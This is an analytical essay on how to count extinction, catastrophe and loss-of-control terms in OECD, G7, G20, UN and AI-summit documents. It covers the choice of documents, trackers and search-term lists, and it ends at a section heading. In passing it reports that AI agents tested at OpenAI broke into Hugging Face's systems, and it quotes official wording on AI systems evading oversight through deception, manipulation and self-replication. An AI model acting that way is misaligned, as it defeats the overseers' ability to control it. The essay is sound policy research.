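# Counting Extinction, Catastrophe and Loss-of-Control Terms in Intergovernmental AI Documents, 2019–2026

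## The documents, the terms and the question

Researchers and commentators sometimes gauge how seriously governments take the most extreme dangers of artificial intelligence by counting terms such as "extinction", "catastrophic" and "loss of control" in intergovernmental texts on AI, then comparing the totals across years and institutions. The totals can suggest opposite conclusions. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief titled *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Seven months earlier, governments at an AI summit in New Delhi had endorsed a declaration that contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety", as a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) pointed out.

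Neither text shows that governments as a whole had become more or less worried. Appointed experts wrote the brief, and no government had to accept any of it. The declaration needed wording that dozens of governments could endorse. The copy in AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries as endorsers, along with the European Union and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. A count that combines the two texts depends on the mix of documents at least as much as on what governments think, so before any counting it matters who wrote each text and who had to agree to it.

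### The four bodies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sets standards and publishes research on economic policy. It has 38 member countries, according to its *Members and partners*, and the European Union takes part in its work. China, India and Russia are not members. The G7 is a political forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The G20 consists of 19 large economies, including China, India and Russia, plus the European Union and the African Union. The United Nations has 193 member states.

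All seven G7 countries also belong to the OECD, the G20 and the UN, so a phrase adopted by all four bodies is not four independent signs of concern. Bodies also pick up phrases from one another. In 2016 Japan's communications minister proposed eight principles for AI to G7 colleagues, together with international rules that would keep AI networks "controllable by human beings". The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, finds those principles very similar to the ones that the OECD and then the G20 adopted.

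A separate series of AI summits began in England in November 2023. The first summit produced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK Government published. A host government invites the participants to each summit, and each country decides whether to endorse the declaration. No standing organisation runs the series. It is a useful comparison with the four bodies because many of the same governments take part under a different host each time.

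### Kinds of document

The main division runs between negotiated texts, whose wording governments agreed, and texts that appointed experts or an organisation's staff wrote.

Few negotiated texts on AI create legal duties. The OECD's AI Principles are a Recommendation, which is not binding. Only an OECD Decision binds members, except those that abstained when the governing Council adopted it, according to the OECD's overview of its legal instruments. UN General Assembly resolutions are also recommendations, and only the Security Council can pass resolutions that bind member states, according to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for organisers of student simulations. According to the guide, because nobody can compel a government to act on a General Assembly resolution, the best way to get it to act is to have it agree to the text, so delegations care a great deal about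 the wording.

In the General Assembly, consensus means adoption without a vote. Delegations spend hours discussing every word of a draft, and if nobody then asks for a vote, the Assembly adopts it. A single request ends consensus, even if the other 192 members are content, but roughly 80% of the Assembly's resolutions still pass by consensus. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because a government can let a resolution through and then take the floor to explain its reservations. If a word appears in a consensus resolution, then no government disliked it enough to force a vote, but not all 193 necessarily wanted it.

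The effect of an objection depends on the body. In the General Assembly, an objector can force a vote but may well lose it. A United Nations meeting record shows that this happened in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the AI panel, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The G7 and G20 do not vote, so a determined holdout can get a sentence softened or stop the text from being issued in every member's name. At an AI summit, a government that dislikes the declaration can decline to sign it, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris in 2025.

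When a G20 meeting fails to reach full agreement, the country in the chair often issues a chair's statement or chair's summary instead. The finance ministers and central bank governors produced one on 1 September 2026, at their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. According to a footnote in G20 (2026), all members present agreed to it except China, which objected to four paragraphs on the world economy, trade imbalances and sovereign debt. The passages on AI, which cover growth and financial risk among other things, are in other paragraphs, so every member present accepted the AI wording even though the whole document lacks consensus. Some chair's statements reflect less agreement. The one in the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), from a meeting in Cape Town, reports in the third person what "the meeting" noted and recognised, and a chair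 can write such an account without getting everyone present to approve each sentence.

One day after Asheville, G20 innovation ministers did reach consensus in Chapel Hill, also in North Carolina, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Ministerial statements cover the subjects in the ministers' portfolios. The Chapel Hill text, published in full as G20 (2026), has six parts: innovation policy, AI in public services, workforce training, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. That agenda leaves little room to discuss human extinction, regardless of what the ministers believe about it. AI may also be only one of several topics. When G20 digital economy ministers met in Maceió, Brazil, in 2024, their declaration, G20 (2024), also covered internet access, digital government and the integrity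 of online information. Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted ministerial declaration on digital and technology* (2026), an entry in a database of government measures, lists four priorities for the declaration adopted in Paris in May 2026, including secure AI and AI adoption.

Drafts of negotiated texts seldom become public. An exception is the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working paper containing a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration. It went to EU delegations on 10 February, nine days before the summit adopted the text. The draft has placeholders for the endorsing countries, and the only other differences from the final version are corrections of spelling, grammar and punctuation.

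Governments have less control over texts by staff and experts. An organisation's secretariat, its permanent staff, may show a study to member governments before publication, but those governments do not settle it line by line. The UN panel is more independent still. The General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025, together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance among member states, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. Governments choose the panel's members, who serve in a personal capacity and report on AI outside the military field. The panel's press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Governments are still its intended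 readers. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, with its reports feeding into the Global Dialogue, whose first meeting opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026.

Speakers don't need anyone else's consent for what they say. In *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, an Associated Press report from the General Assembly, Borenstein (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI and that, less than an hour later, Donald Trump ridiculed people who think that "AI is going to kill us all". Both speeches are part of the record of the same UN meeting, but neither commits the UN to anything.

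### The main texts, 2019 to autumn 2026

| Date | Body | Text | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD | Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Principles) | Negotiated, non-binding |
| June 2019 | G20 | G20 AI Principles, under Japan's presidency | Negotiated, non-binding |
| October 2023 | G7 | Leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process | Leaders' statement |
| November 2023 | AI summit | Bletchley Declaration | Summit declaration |
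| March 2024 | UN | General Assembly resolution 78/265 | Negotiated, non-binding |
| May 2024 | OECD | Revised AI Principles | Negotiated, non-binding |
| May 2024 | AI summit | Seoul Declaration | Summit declaration |
| September 2024 | G20 | Digital economy ministers' declaration, Maceió | Ministerial statement |
| September 2024 | UN | Global Digital Compact | Negotiated, non-binding |
| February 2025 | AI summit | Paris statement | Summit declaration |
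| June 2025 | G7 | Leaders' statement on AI, Kananaskis | Leaders' statement |
| August 2025 | UN | General Assembly resolution 79/325, creating the AI panel | Negotiated, non-binding |
| September 2025 | G20 | AI task force statement, Cape Town | Chair's statement |
| February 2026 | AI summit | New Delhi Declaration | Summit declaration |
| May 2026 | G7 | Digital and technology ministers' declaration, Paris | Ministerial statement |
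| July 2026 | UN | AI panel's Preliminary Report | Expert report |
| September 2026 | G20 | Innovation ministers' statement, Chapel Hill | Ministerial statement |
| September 2026 | UN | AI panel's brief on losing human control | Expert report |

The Preliminary Report in this table is the first publication of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The panel released it on 1 July and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

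### The risk terms

Extinction risk has the narrowest meaning of the terms that people search for. It is the chance that humanity dies out. Existential risk is wider because it includes catastrophes that people could survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in the early 2000s to cover extinction and any other outcome that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that can never be overthrown.

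Catastrophic risk is a broader term still. It means harm on a very large scale, including harm from which the world eventually recovers, but there is no generally agreed threshold. Almost any definition would include a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people, but only some would include a crash of the financial system. Two documents can therefore both warn of "catastrophic" risks from AI while referring to quite different events.

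Unlike "extinction" and "catastrophe", "loss of control" describes a situation rather than an amount of damage. Under the UN panel's definition, humans have lost control when they cannot reliably steer, restrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. The definition does not depend on how much harm follows. The panel's brief concerns AI agents that, while being tested at OpenAI, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel distinguished what that incident showed from the more serious outcomes it thinks possible with more capable agents. A catastrophe could also happen without loss of control. For example, someone might cause one by using an AI model to help design a pathogen, even though the model did exactly what its user asked.

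A combined count of "extinction", "catastrophic" and "loss of control" therefore mixes severity with cause. The count may still be useful, but a rise could mean that drafters now fear worse outcomes, or only that they have begun to discuss a particular cause of harm.

### What people hope to learn from counting

Researchers use "text as data" to mean systematically counting or classifying what documents contain, rather than reading each one closely as a historian or lawyer would. An analyst chooses a set of documents, called the corpus, and a list of search terms. A program then finds every occurrence of a listed term, called a hit, whether or not the sentence around it concerns a danger from AI. Longer documents tend to contain more hits, so the analyst usually divides the number of hits by the length of the text before comparing documents.

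Small choices about search terms can change the result. The panel's web page gives the title of its brief in two wordings, one with "Losing Human Control" and one with "Loss of Human Control", and a search for the exact phrase "loss of control" would find neither. Trump announced in the same General Assembly speech that artificial intelligence would officially be called "super intelligence" from then on. The leaders who spoke afterwards kept the old name, but an analyst who searches for "artificial intelligence" may now miss some American documents.

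Counting is useful because anyone can repeat it. CEPA's claim about the missing words in the New Delhi declaration is correct and takes a few seconds to check. CEPA is less exact when it quotes the declaration as holding that "potential security aspects remain important". The declaration says that deepening the understanding of those aspects "remains important".

People most often want a count to measure attention, since drafters who mention a danger repeatedly presumably gave it some weight. Counts from several years also let them look for change. CEPA sees a gradual shift from the Bletchley summit through Seoul and Paris to New Delhi, with governments coming to treat AI less as a hazard and more as an economic asset. That may well be right, but each summit had its own host, agenda and set of endorsing countries, and any of these could alter the vocabulary even if no government changed its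 views.

The most ambitious use is to infer drafters' choices, especially what they chose to leave out. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from a research group at the Atlantic Council, notes that the New Delhi declaration mentions neither the UN's AI panel nor the Global Dialogue, and interprets the omission as a sign of deeper fragmentation in AI governance. But the United States and Paraguay, the two countries that voted against the appointment of the panel's members that month, both endorsed the declaration, and they might not have done so if it had welcomed the panel. Or perhaps nobody ever proposed a sentence welcoming it. The draft of 10 February already lacked one, which rules out a deletion in the last nine days, but that draft was itself a revision, and only the earlier versions could show whether someone had removed such a sentence.

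## Choosing the documents: archives, trackers and versions

To show that a risk term has become rarer, an analyst needs a fixed set of documents in which to count it. Building that set usually takes longer than counting the words. The analyst has to write a rule for which documents to include, find the texts, choose one version of each, convert the files to clean text, record what each document is and how long it is, and remove duplicates. Mistakes at these steps are easy to miss because the counting program still returns a number.

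### The inclusion rule

The rule for including documents should not depend on the terms being counted. A corpus gathered by searching for "existential risk" cannot show how common the phrase is, because every document in it contains the phrase. Choosing the texts that commentators discuss most is a milder form of the same mistake, since alarming declarations probably attract more comment than dull ones. The corpus must also include documents with no risk terms, so the G20 innovation ministers' statement from Chapel Hill belongs in it as much as the Bletchley Declaration does.

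One workable rule would include every English text on AI that the OECD Council, the leaders or ministers of the G7 and G20, or the UN General Assembly adopted between 1 January 2019 and 5 December 2026. "On AI" is the difficult part to define. Requiring "artificial intelligence" in the title would include two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, 78/265 on trustworthy AI systems and 78/311 on helping countries build AI capacity, but would exclude the Global Digital Compact, in which AI governance is one of five objectives. Accepting any text that mentions AI would include the Compact, but also long communiqués with one clause on AI and several pages on climate, debt and war. Risk words in those pages would then be counted as if they were about AI. A third option is to require a section or several consecutive paragraphs on AI and to count only that part. This avoids both problems, though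 someone has to decide where each passage starts and ends.

Relying on a list of landmark texts can bias a count, as the General Assembly's two 2024 resolutions on AI show. The United States led the negotiation of 78/265, and China led that of 78/311, which had more than 140 co-sponsors. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* (2026), an annotated catalogue from a foundation that works on sustainable development, describes 78/311 as the counterweight to 78/265 because it is about gaps in computing power, data and skills, not risk. An analyst whose list has only 78/265 will probably find the Assembly more concerned with safety in 2024 than an analyst who includes both.

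The rule also needs an end date, after which the analyst should check again for documents posted late. In September 2026, two months after the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Hariri Foundation still found no official co-chairs' summary among the meeting's online resources.

### What each archive offers and misses

The UN Digital Library is the best place to identify a UN document. Its entry for the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) gives the resolution's symbol (A/RES/79/1), its adoption date (22 September 2024), and the symbols of the draft and the meeting record. It also shows that the resolution was adopted without a vote, and links to the text in the six official UN languages and German. But the library has a second entry under the same title for the voting data, so someone who downloads search results in bulk may count the resolution twice. A search by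 symbol will also miss any report that a UN body published only on its own website.

The UN's Official Document System stores each language version of a document as a separate file. A search for the English word "existential" finds nothing in the Russian version of the Pact for the Future, *Пакт во имя будущего* (UN General Assembly, 2024), so the inclusion rule must also specify the language. Counting in several languages would require a separate term list for each.

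Speeches are harder because their official source, the verbatim record, contains English speeches as delivered and all others in translation. When President Gabriel Boric of Chile addressed the General Assembly in Spanish, for instance, the English record could only give a translator's version. An English search of such a speech partly measures the translator's choice of words. Delegations can also submit corrections, after which the UN reissues the record on the Official Document System, so an official record can exist in two versions.

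The UN also publishes machine transcripts, as plain text or in a structured, machine-readable format. They're convenient, but each page carries a notice that they are not official records. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) is the transcript of a Security Council debate from September 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who briefed the Council that day, appears in it as "Joshua Vencio" and later as "Professor Benjio". His speech is labelled only "Professor", as is the next one, by Yejin Choi of Stanford, so a search by name would miss both the person and the affiliation. One of Bengio's main warnings reads "the loss of human control to advance the AI", where he presumably said "of advanced AI". The core search terms (extinct\*, existential, catastroph\*, and "loss of control" with its direct variants) still catch this sentence,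 but a slightly different transcription error would have hidden it. The transcripts are best for locating passages, which the analyst can then check against the verbatim record.

The G7 and G20 have no permanent secretariat, so the government holding the presidency publishes that year's documents, often on a website that goes offline soon after its term ends. The University of Toronto's G7 and G20 archives are valuable because they keep communiqués and ministerial statements from many presidencies together, but they also host papers by the university's researchers. For example, an appendix to *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton 2025) reprints the AI commitments that G7 leaders made from 2018 to 2024. A program that downloads everything would collect those commitments twice, from the original communiqués and from the paper, and might file Kirton's analysis as a G7 text.

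The OECD's online compendium of legal instruments is the place to get its AI Principles, but the current text differs from the one governments adopted in 2019. The OECD changed the definition of an AI system in 2023. In May 2024, according to the Hariri Foundation, it added material on privacy, intellectual property, safety and information integrity. Dating today's version to 2019 would place some 2024 vocabulary five years too early. OECD.AI, the organisation's policy observatory, is better for finding leads than for defining a corpus, because much of what it lists is national policy that no intergovernmental body negotiated.

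### One resolution, three texts

Resolution A/RES/79/1 shows how heavily term counts depend on what is treated as one document. The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) is a booklet edition of that resolution. The Pact itself contains 56 actions on subjects ranging from hunger to outer space, with the Global Digital Compact as its first annex and the Declaration on Future Generations as its second. All three share one symbol, one date and, in the official version, one file. A catalogue with one row per symbol has to treat them as a single text, and that row is likely to be labelled "AI" because the Compact created the mandate for the UN's AI panel.

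In the second paragraph of the Pact, heads of state and government declare that they are "confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks", which gives two hits on the core list. A third comes in the introduction to the chapter on peace and security, where they warn that a nuclear war "could pose an existential threat to humanity". Neither the Compact nor the Declaration contains a core-list term. Counting the whole resolution would therefore give the Compact, the UN's main AI text of 2024, at least three hits instead of zero.

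Nothing in the wording of the opening sentence connects it to AI, though some delegations may have had AI in mind. The sentence names no particular danger and adds only that people's choices cause many of them. The only danger that the Pact specifically names as an existential threat is nuclear war. An analyst who keeps the sentence should enter it as a statement about global risks in general.

The Compact's own language on danger is milder. Its introduction warns of "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known" from emerging technologies, and the section on AI promises "robust human oversight of artificial intelligence systems". Neither phrase is on the core list.

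Treating the resolution as three documents removes the false hits, but it splits the material on AI between the Compact and the Pact. The Compact covers only the non-military domain, so what governments agreed about lethal autonomous weapons and military uses of AI is in the Pact, under Action 27. Most of the Compact concerns other digital matters, such as internet access and data protection, and its section on AI takes up about three of its fifteen pages. An analyst who wants everything in the resolution on AI has to take that section, a few paragraphs from elsewhere in the Compact and a few more from the Pact, and record them as extracts.

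A program may also split the file in the wrong place. In text extracted from the booklet, the heading of the first annex comes after the Compact's opening page instead of before it. If the program splits the file at that heading, it assigns the passage about "new risks for humanity" to the Pact instead of the Compact.

### Versions, duplicates and clean text

The Pact for the Future exists in at least four English versions with the same opening: the draft that the President of the General Assembly submitted two days before the adoption (*The Pact for the Future*, 2024), the adopted resolution, the booklet and a UN web page (*Pact for the Future*). A program that collects all four counts eight hits for one sentence that governments adopted once.

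An unofficial copy of the *Pact for the Future* on the website of an organisation called The Youth Cafe is harder to handle. It has the same title but a different opening, in which humanity "faces a range of potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and appears to be an earlier draft. A check for identical files would not remove it. It might not remove the four matching versions either, because they differ in layout and paragraph numbering. Software can flag files that share most of their wording, but a person still has to check the document symbols and dates to decide which one to keep. For a negotiated text, the adopted version from the Official Document System is the safest choice.

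Separately adopted texts belong in the corpus even when they share wording. Drafters often reuse agreed language, which is wording that governments accepted in an earlier document. When the G20 adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's, a different group of governments accepted the words, so both texts count. It helps to mark the borrowed passages, since they are weak evidence of new concern.

Cleaning the text can change the totals. In the booklet, some words are hyphenated across lines, and some contain stray spaces. The draft resolution also has a stray space that turns "peaceful" into "peacef ul". A search would miss "catastrophic" if it were split this way. The phrase "catastrophic and existential risks" runs over a line break in the booklet, so a program that searches for the whole phrase must treat the break as a space.

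Other faults add words. The booklet's twelve-word title appears at the top or bottom of some sixty pages, which adds about 700 words. Each action's heading appears in the table of contents, the body and the file's electronic bookmarks. The heading of Action 27 mentions "potential risks", so an uncleaned file gives three hits for "risks" from one heading. The analyst should remove these repetitions before measuring the length.

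Each document then needs a row of basic facts: the body, the date of adoption, the language, the version, the word count, and whether governments negotiated the text, experts or staff wrote it, or someone delivered it as a speech. Even simple entries need a definition. For the New Delhi declaration, the Hariri Foundation gives 88 endorsing states at adoption and about 92 endorsers including international organisations, while the summit's published copy lists 87 countries. The foundation's page gives five legally binding texts in its catalogue in some places and six in another, and the lists behind the two figures include different numbers of national laws.

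### What the trackers count

Several projects have already assembled documents on AI governance, and it might seem easiest to use one of theirs. They differ in which bodies they cover and, more importantly, in what they count. (The AGORA archive and MIT's mapping of governance documents classify texts by meaning, so they are closer to coding than to word counting.)

| Tracker | Period | Bodies covered | Size | What it counts |
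|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hariri Foundation | 2020–September 2026 | UN, OECD, G7, AI summits, development banks, national governments, companies, researchers | 103 documents | Themes and frames that analysts assigned |
| Turobov and colleagues | 2016–March 2024 | UN, OECD, NATO, World Trade Organization | 714 documents | Themes in policy documents |
| Kirton | To 2025 | G7 leaders' summits | Commitments on AI | Promises, and whether members kept some of them |

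The largest of the three comes from *Moving beyond competition*, a policy paper by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, published by the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge. They collected 363 documents from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization (WTO) and 63 from the UN, using each organisation's own search page or document database. They used ChatGPT to help identify themes, reviewed the results by hand and mapped the connections between themes. The list of documents is in the university's public repository.

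The paper mainly argues that the four organisations' approaches to AI complement one another and that countries should cooperate in five fields, including healthcare and agriculture. It also divides the organisations' writing on AI into three phases. Up to 2018 they mostly wrote about AI's promise. From 2019 to 2021 they paid more attention to ethics and trust, and from 2022 they tried to balance innovation with governance. The paper also covers risk, especially at the OECD, where Turobov and colleagues see a developed approach to identifying and reducing risks in different sectors. But these themes are too broad to provide a yearly frequency for "extinction" or "loss of control". An OECD report on the risk of biased hiring software could support the same theme as one on catastrophic misuse.

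Pooling also means that just over half of the documents come from the OECD and less than a tenth from the UN, so any average across the corpus mainly reflects the OECD. The OECD documents came from a search of its publications, so most are presumably staff studies rather than texts that governments negotiated.

The paper's section on the UN shows how an analysis can go wrong when it does not separate kinds of text. It gives the UN's declared position as being that weapons able to select and kill people without human involvement are "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", but those are Secretary-General Guterres's words. Governments accepted much weaker language in the Pact for the Future. They agreed to pursue talks on an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether it would be binding.

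Kirton covers only the G7 and counts commitments, which researchers identify by reading. One sentence can contain several. In 2018, for example, G7 leaders promised to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalised individuals in developing AI, which counts as three commitments. This method works well for checking whether governments keep their promises. It is much less useful for tracking warnings, because a sentence about a catastrophic danger contains no commitment unless the leaders also promise to act on it.

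The Hariri Foundation's result sounds the most relevant to extreme risk. The foundation coded each of the 103 documents for one or more of nine "frames", the broad ways a text presents AI, and calculated each frame's share of all the frames coded that year. "Safety science" fell from 19% in 2023 to 7% in 2026, while the frame for capacity and unequal access grew nearly fourfold to 24%, becoming the largest. The foundation concludes that the discussion moved from risk to access.

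The decline is in safety science's share of the total, not in the use of any word. The foundation worked from titles, summaries and its analysts' codes, without the full texts. If a 200-page report on development had a chapter on losing control of AI but its summary didn't mention the subject, the coding would probably miss it. Safety science is also only one of the relevant frames. Another is frontier risk, meaning danger from the most capable AI models, and the two together made up a quarter of the total in 2023. Since the shares add up to 100%, safety science's share can fall because analysts code more under other frames, even if the number of safety documents stays the same.

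The starting year also affects the result. Three prominent texts on AI safety appeared within three weeks in autumn 2023: the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, a US executive order and the Bletchley Declaration. A comparison that starts from that peak is likely to show a fall. Starting earlier is an alternative, but the corpus has so few documents from 2021 and 2022 that the foundation calls those years indicative only.

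### When the mix of documents changes

A risk share can also fall because the mix of documents in the corpus changes. Suppose that in each of two years, 40% of a security forum's AI documents and 10% of a development agency's mention catastrophic risk. The analyst includes the same number of forum documents each year but increases the number of agency documents from 10 to 30, which lowers the combined share.

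| Invented example | Year 1: documents | Of which mention catastrophic risk | Year 2: documents | Of which mention catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security forum | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Development agency | 10 | 1 | 30 | 3 |
| Whole corpus | 20 | 5 (25%) | 40 | 7 (17.5%) |

The share drops from 25% to 17.5%, while the number of documents that mention catastrophic risk rises, although neither body changed how it writes. It would be wrong to conclude from these figures that governments were becoming either less or more concerned about catastrophe. If the analyst instead calculates a share for each body and averages the two with equal weight, the result is 25% in both years.

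Something like this may have affected the Hariri Foundation's figures. The foundation chose documents for readers who work on sustainable development, starting with 65 and later adding 38. It found many of them by tracing backwards from the newest texts to the ones that led to them. That method favours older documents that led to texts prominent in 2026 over those that did not. The 2026 entries include the World Bank's *World Development Report*, which is about AI and economic development and would be unlikely to discuss safety science at length in any year.

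The direction of the foundation's finding could still be right, and some of its other evidence does not depend on the mix of documents. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the international network of such institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December. These are the same organisations under new names, so the choice of documents cannot explain the change. But they are technical institutes, and their names are poor evidence of what the G20 or the General Assembly wrote about extinction. The foundation thinks that safety language moved into technical evaluation and into the UN while political summits turned to other subjects.

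The mix of topics can also change within a series. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, covered bias, privacy and environmental harm. The 2026 edition left them out and concentrated on risks from the most capable models, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Terms for extreme risk could therefore take up a larger share of the 2026 edition even if it contained no more text about extreme risk than the 2025 edition.

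The best protection is to publish a separate series for each body and each kind of document, so that one year's G7 leaders' statement is compared with the next year's, and one General Assembly resolution on AI with another. Anyone who also wants a combined figure should keep each body's weight constant and publish the list of documents, so that others can check whether a different selection would change the result.

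No published full-text series of risk terms seems to cover the OECD, G7, G20 and UN together. Turobov and colleagues leave out the G7 and G20, Kirton counts commitments at G7 summits, and the Hariri Foundation's annotated register of 65 entries includes no G20 declaration. The Cambridge dataset is probably the best starting point. Without NATO and the WTO, it has 426 documents, but 85% come from the OECD, and the collection stops in March 2024, before the OECD revised its AI Principles and the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact and set up its AI panel.

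## Building the list of search terms

After collecting the documents, the analyst has to decide which words to search for. People are bad at this, even if they use a search engine every day. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly politics students, to list words that would pick out posts about Obamacare, the American health insurance law, from 10,000 tweets containing "healthcare". Half of them listed eight words or fewer. Together they listed 149 different words, but 66% of those appeared on only one person's list, and no two lists were the same. A second task, about the Boston Marathon bombing, gave similar results. When the researchers used each person's Boston list to collect tweets, the average mood of the tweets depended heavily on whose list they used.

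Almost every word on the lists is obviously relevant once you see it, including the words that 42 of the 43 people missed, so the participants didn't lack knowledge. King and colleagues conclude that people are poor at recalling search terms but very good at recognising them. Taking candidate terms from the documents and judging each one is therefore better than writing the whole list from memory.

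### From seed terms to a working list

The analyst begins with a few seed terms, which for extreme AI risk are probably "extinction", "existential", "catastrophic" and "loss of control". Searching for a word's stem, marked with an asterisk, also finds its other forms, so catastroph\* finds both "catastrophe" and "catastrophic". A stem that is too short also matches irrelevant words. In the Bletchley Declaration, all six hits for exist\* are the word "existing".

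The next step is to read each hit with the sentences around it, to catch false hits and find new terms. In the UK Government's text of the declaration, "catastrophic" appears once, in a sentence about "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Three sentences earlier, the declaration mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", an indirect way of saying that AI systems might not do what people want. A search for "issues of control" then finds the phrase again three paragraphs later, in a paragraph with none of the seed terms.

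Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, expanded a Chinese list in much the same way. They started with 通用人工智能, "artificial general intelligence", and their searches led them to 生存风险, "existential risk", and 对齐, "alignment". They wanted statements illustrating how experts in the two countries describe the dangers and did not intend the search to be systematic, so they could keep adding terms as they went. Someone counting terms has to search every document again for each new term, including the oldest documents, or the counts for earlier years will omit terms that are included in later ones.

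Reading only the text around known hits misses documents that have none. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) contains no seed term, although one paragraph is about AI systems escaping human oversight. The analyst therefore has to read some documents from start to finish, whether or not the search found anything in them. The analyst should also set aside a second batch of documents for testing the list and not use them to build it.

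Reading in full is practical for negotiated texts, many of which are only a few pages long, but much harder for hundreds of OECD staff reports. For large collections, King and colleagues developed software that suggests new search terms based on the mistakes of a program trained to sort the documents. A person then accepts or rejects each suggestion.

### The core and broad lists

The core list contains words that directly name an extreme outcome or loss of control. The broad list adds less direct wordings for the same dangers. Most of these additions come from the Bletchley and Seoul texts and from the G7's voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (October 2023).

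| Entry | List | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| extinct\* | Core | Finds "extinct" and "extinction" |
| existential | Core | Finds "existential risk" and "existential threat"; a shorter stem would find "existing" |
| catastroph\* | Core | Finds "catastrophe", "catastrophic" and "catastrophically" |
| "loss of control" | Core | The usual name for this danger |
| "loss of human control", "losing control", "losing human control" | Core | Common variants that the exact phrase above would miss |
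| "issues of control" | Broad | Bletchley's milder wording for control problems |
| "evade human oversight", with "evades" and "evading" | Broad | Seoul's description of a system escaping supervision |
| self-replicat\* | Broad | The G7 code has "self-replicating"; other texts have "self-replicate" |
| "autonomous replication" | Broad | Seoul's term for AI systems copying themselves |
| misalign\* | Broad | Finds "misalignment", meaning that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend |

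Several plausible words are on neither list. "Control" or "controls" appears three times in the G7 code. Two are in "security controls" and "access controls", which protect computer systems from intruders, and the third is about AI systems controlling physical equipment. "Human oversight" appears once in the Bletchley Declaration, in a list of good practices that also includes privacy and fairness. It appears three times in the Seoul statement, but only one is about a system evading oversight.

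It is harder to decide whether to include "severe risks". The phrase appears six times in the AI Seoul Summit statement, where "severe" means much the same as "catastrophic". But drafters also write about severe risks to banks, supply chains and public health, so searching a G20 communiqué for the phrase would return a lot of unrelated material.

Neither list includes "biological weapons", so both miss the Seoul paragraph on AI systems that could help terrorists or other non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons. Both also miss the G7 code's line on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Adding "biological weapons" would catch the Seoul paragraph, but also a great deal of ordinary disarmament language across the UN's documents. As it stands, the broad list is much better at finding loss of control than catastrophic misuse, so a rise in its total should not be taken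 as a rise in concern about both.

### Testing the lists on three passages

The table gives the number of hits in the full official text of each document.

| Document | Wording found | Core-list hits | Additional broad-list hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | "catastrophic"; "issues of control" (twice) | 1 | 2 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | "evade human oversight"; "autonomous replication"; "misalignment" | 0 | 3 |
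| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | "self-replicating" | 0 | 1 |

A search using the core list finds only the Bletchley passage, so an analyst who used that list alone would wrongly report that the Seoul and Hiroshima texts contain nothing on extreme risk. Paragraph 1.4 of the Seoul statement is more specific about losing control than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It describes how a system might escape oversight by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without human approval.

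The broad list matches all three passages, but several of its entries came from them, so this is not evidence that the list works well in general. Measuring how often it misses relevant passages requires texts that were not used to build it.

A person or a model also has to decide whether the Hiroshima hit is about catastrophe. The G7 code refers to risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" in one of seven bullet points, alongside others on biased systems and disinformation. It doesn't say how bad the result might be. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self replication risk* treats the code's warnings about self-replication and weapons as tacit endorsement of the view that AI may pose an existential risk. That is a possible interpretation, but the code never uses the word "existential".

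Press reports cannot replace the official text as a source of search terms, because journalists paraphrase. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) begins with AI's ability "to dodge human control" and quotes the statement further down. "Dodge" is the reporter's word and does not appear in the statement, so it does not belong on the list.

### Hits that are not about catastrophic risk from AI

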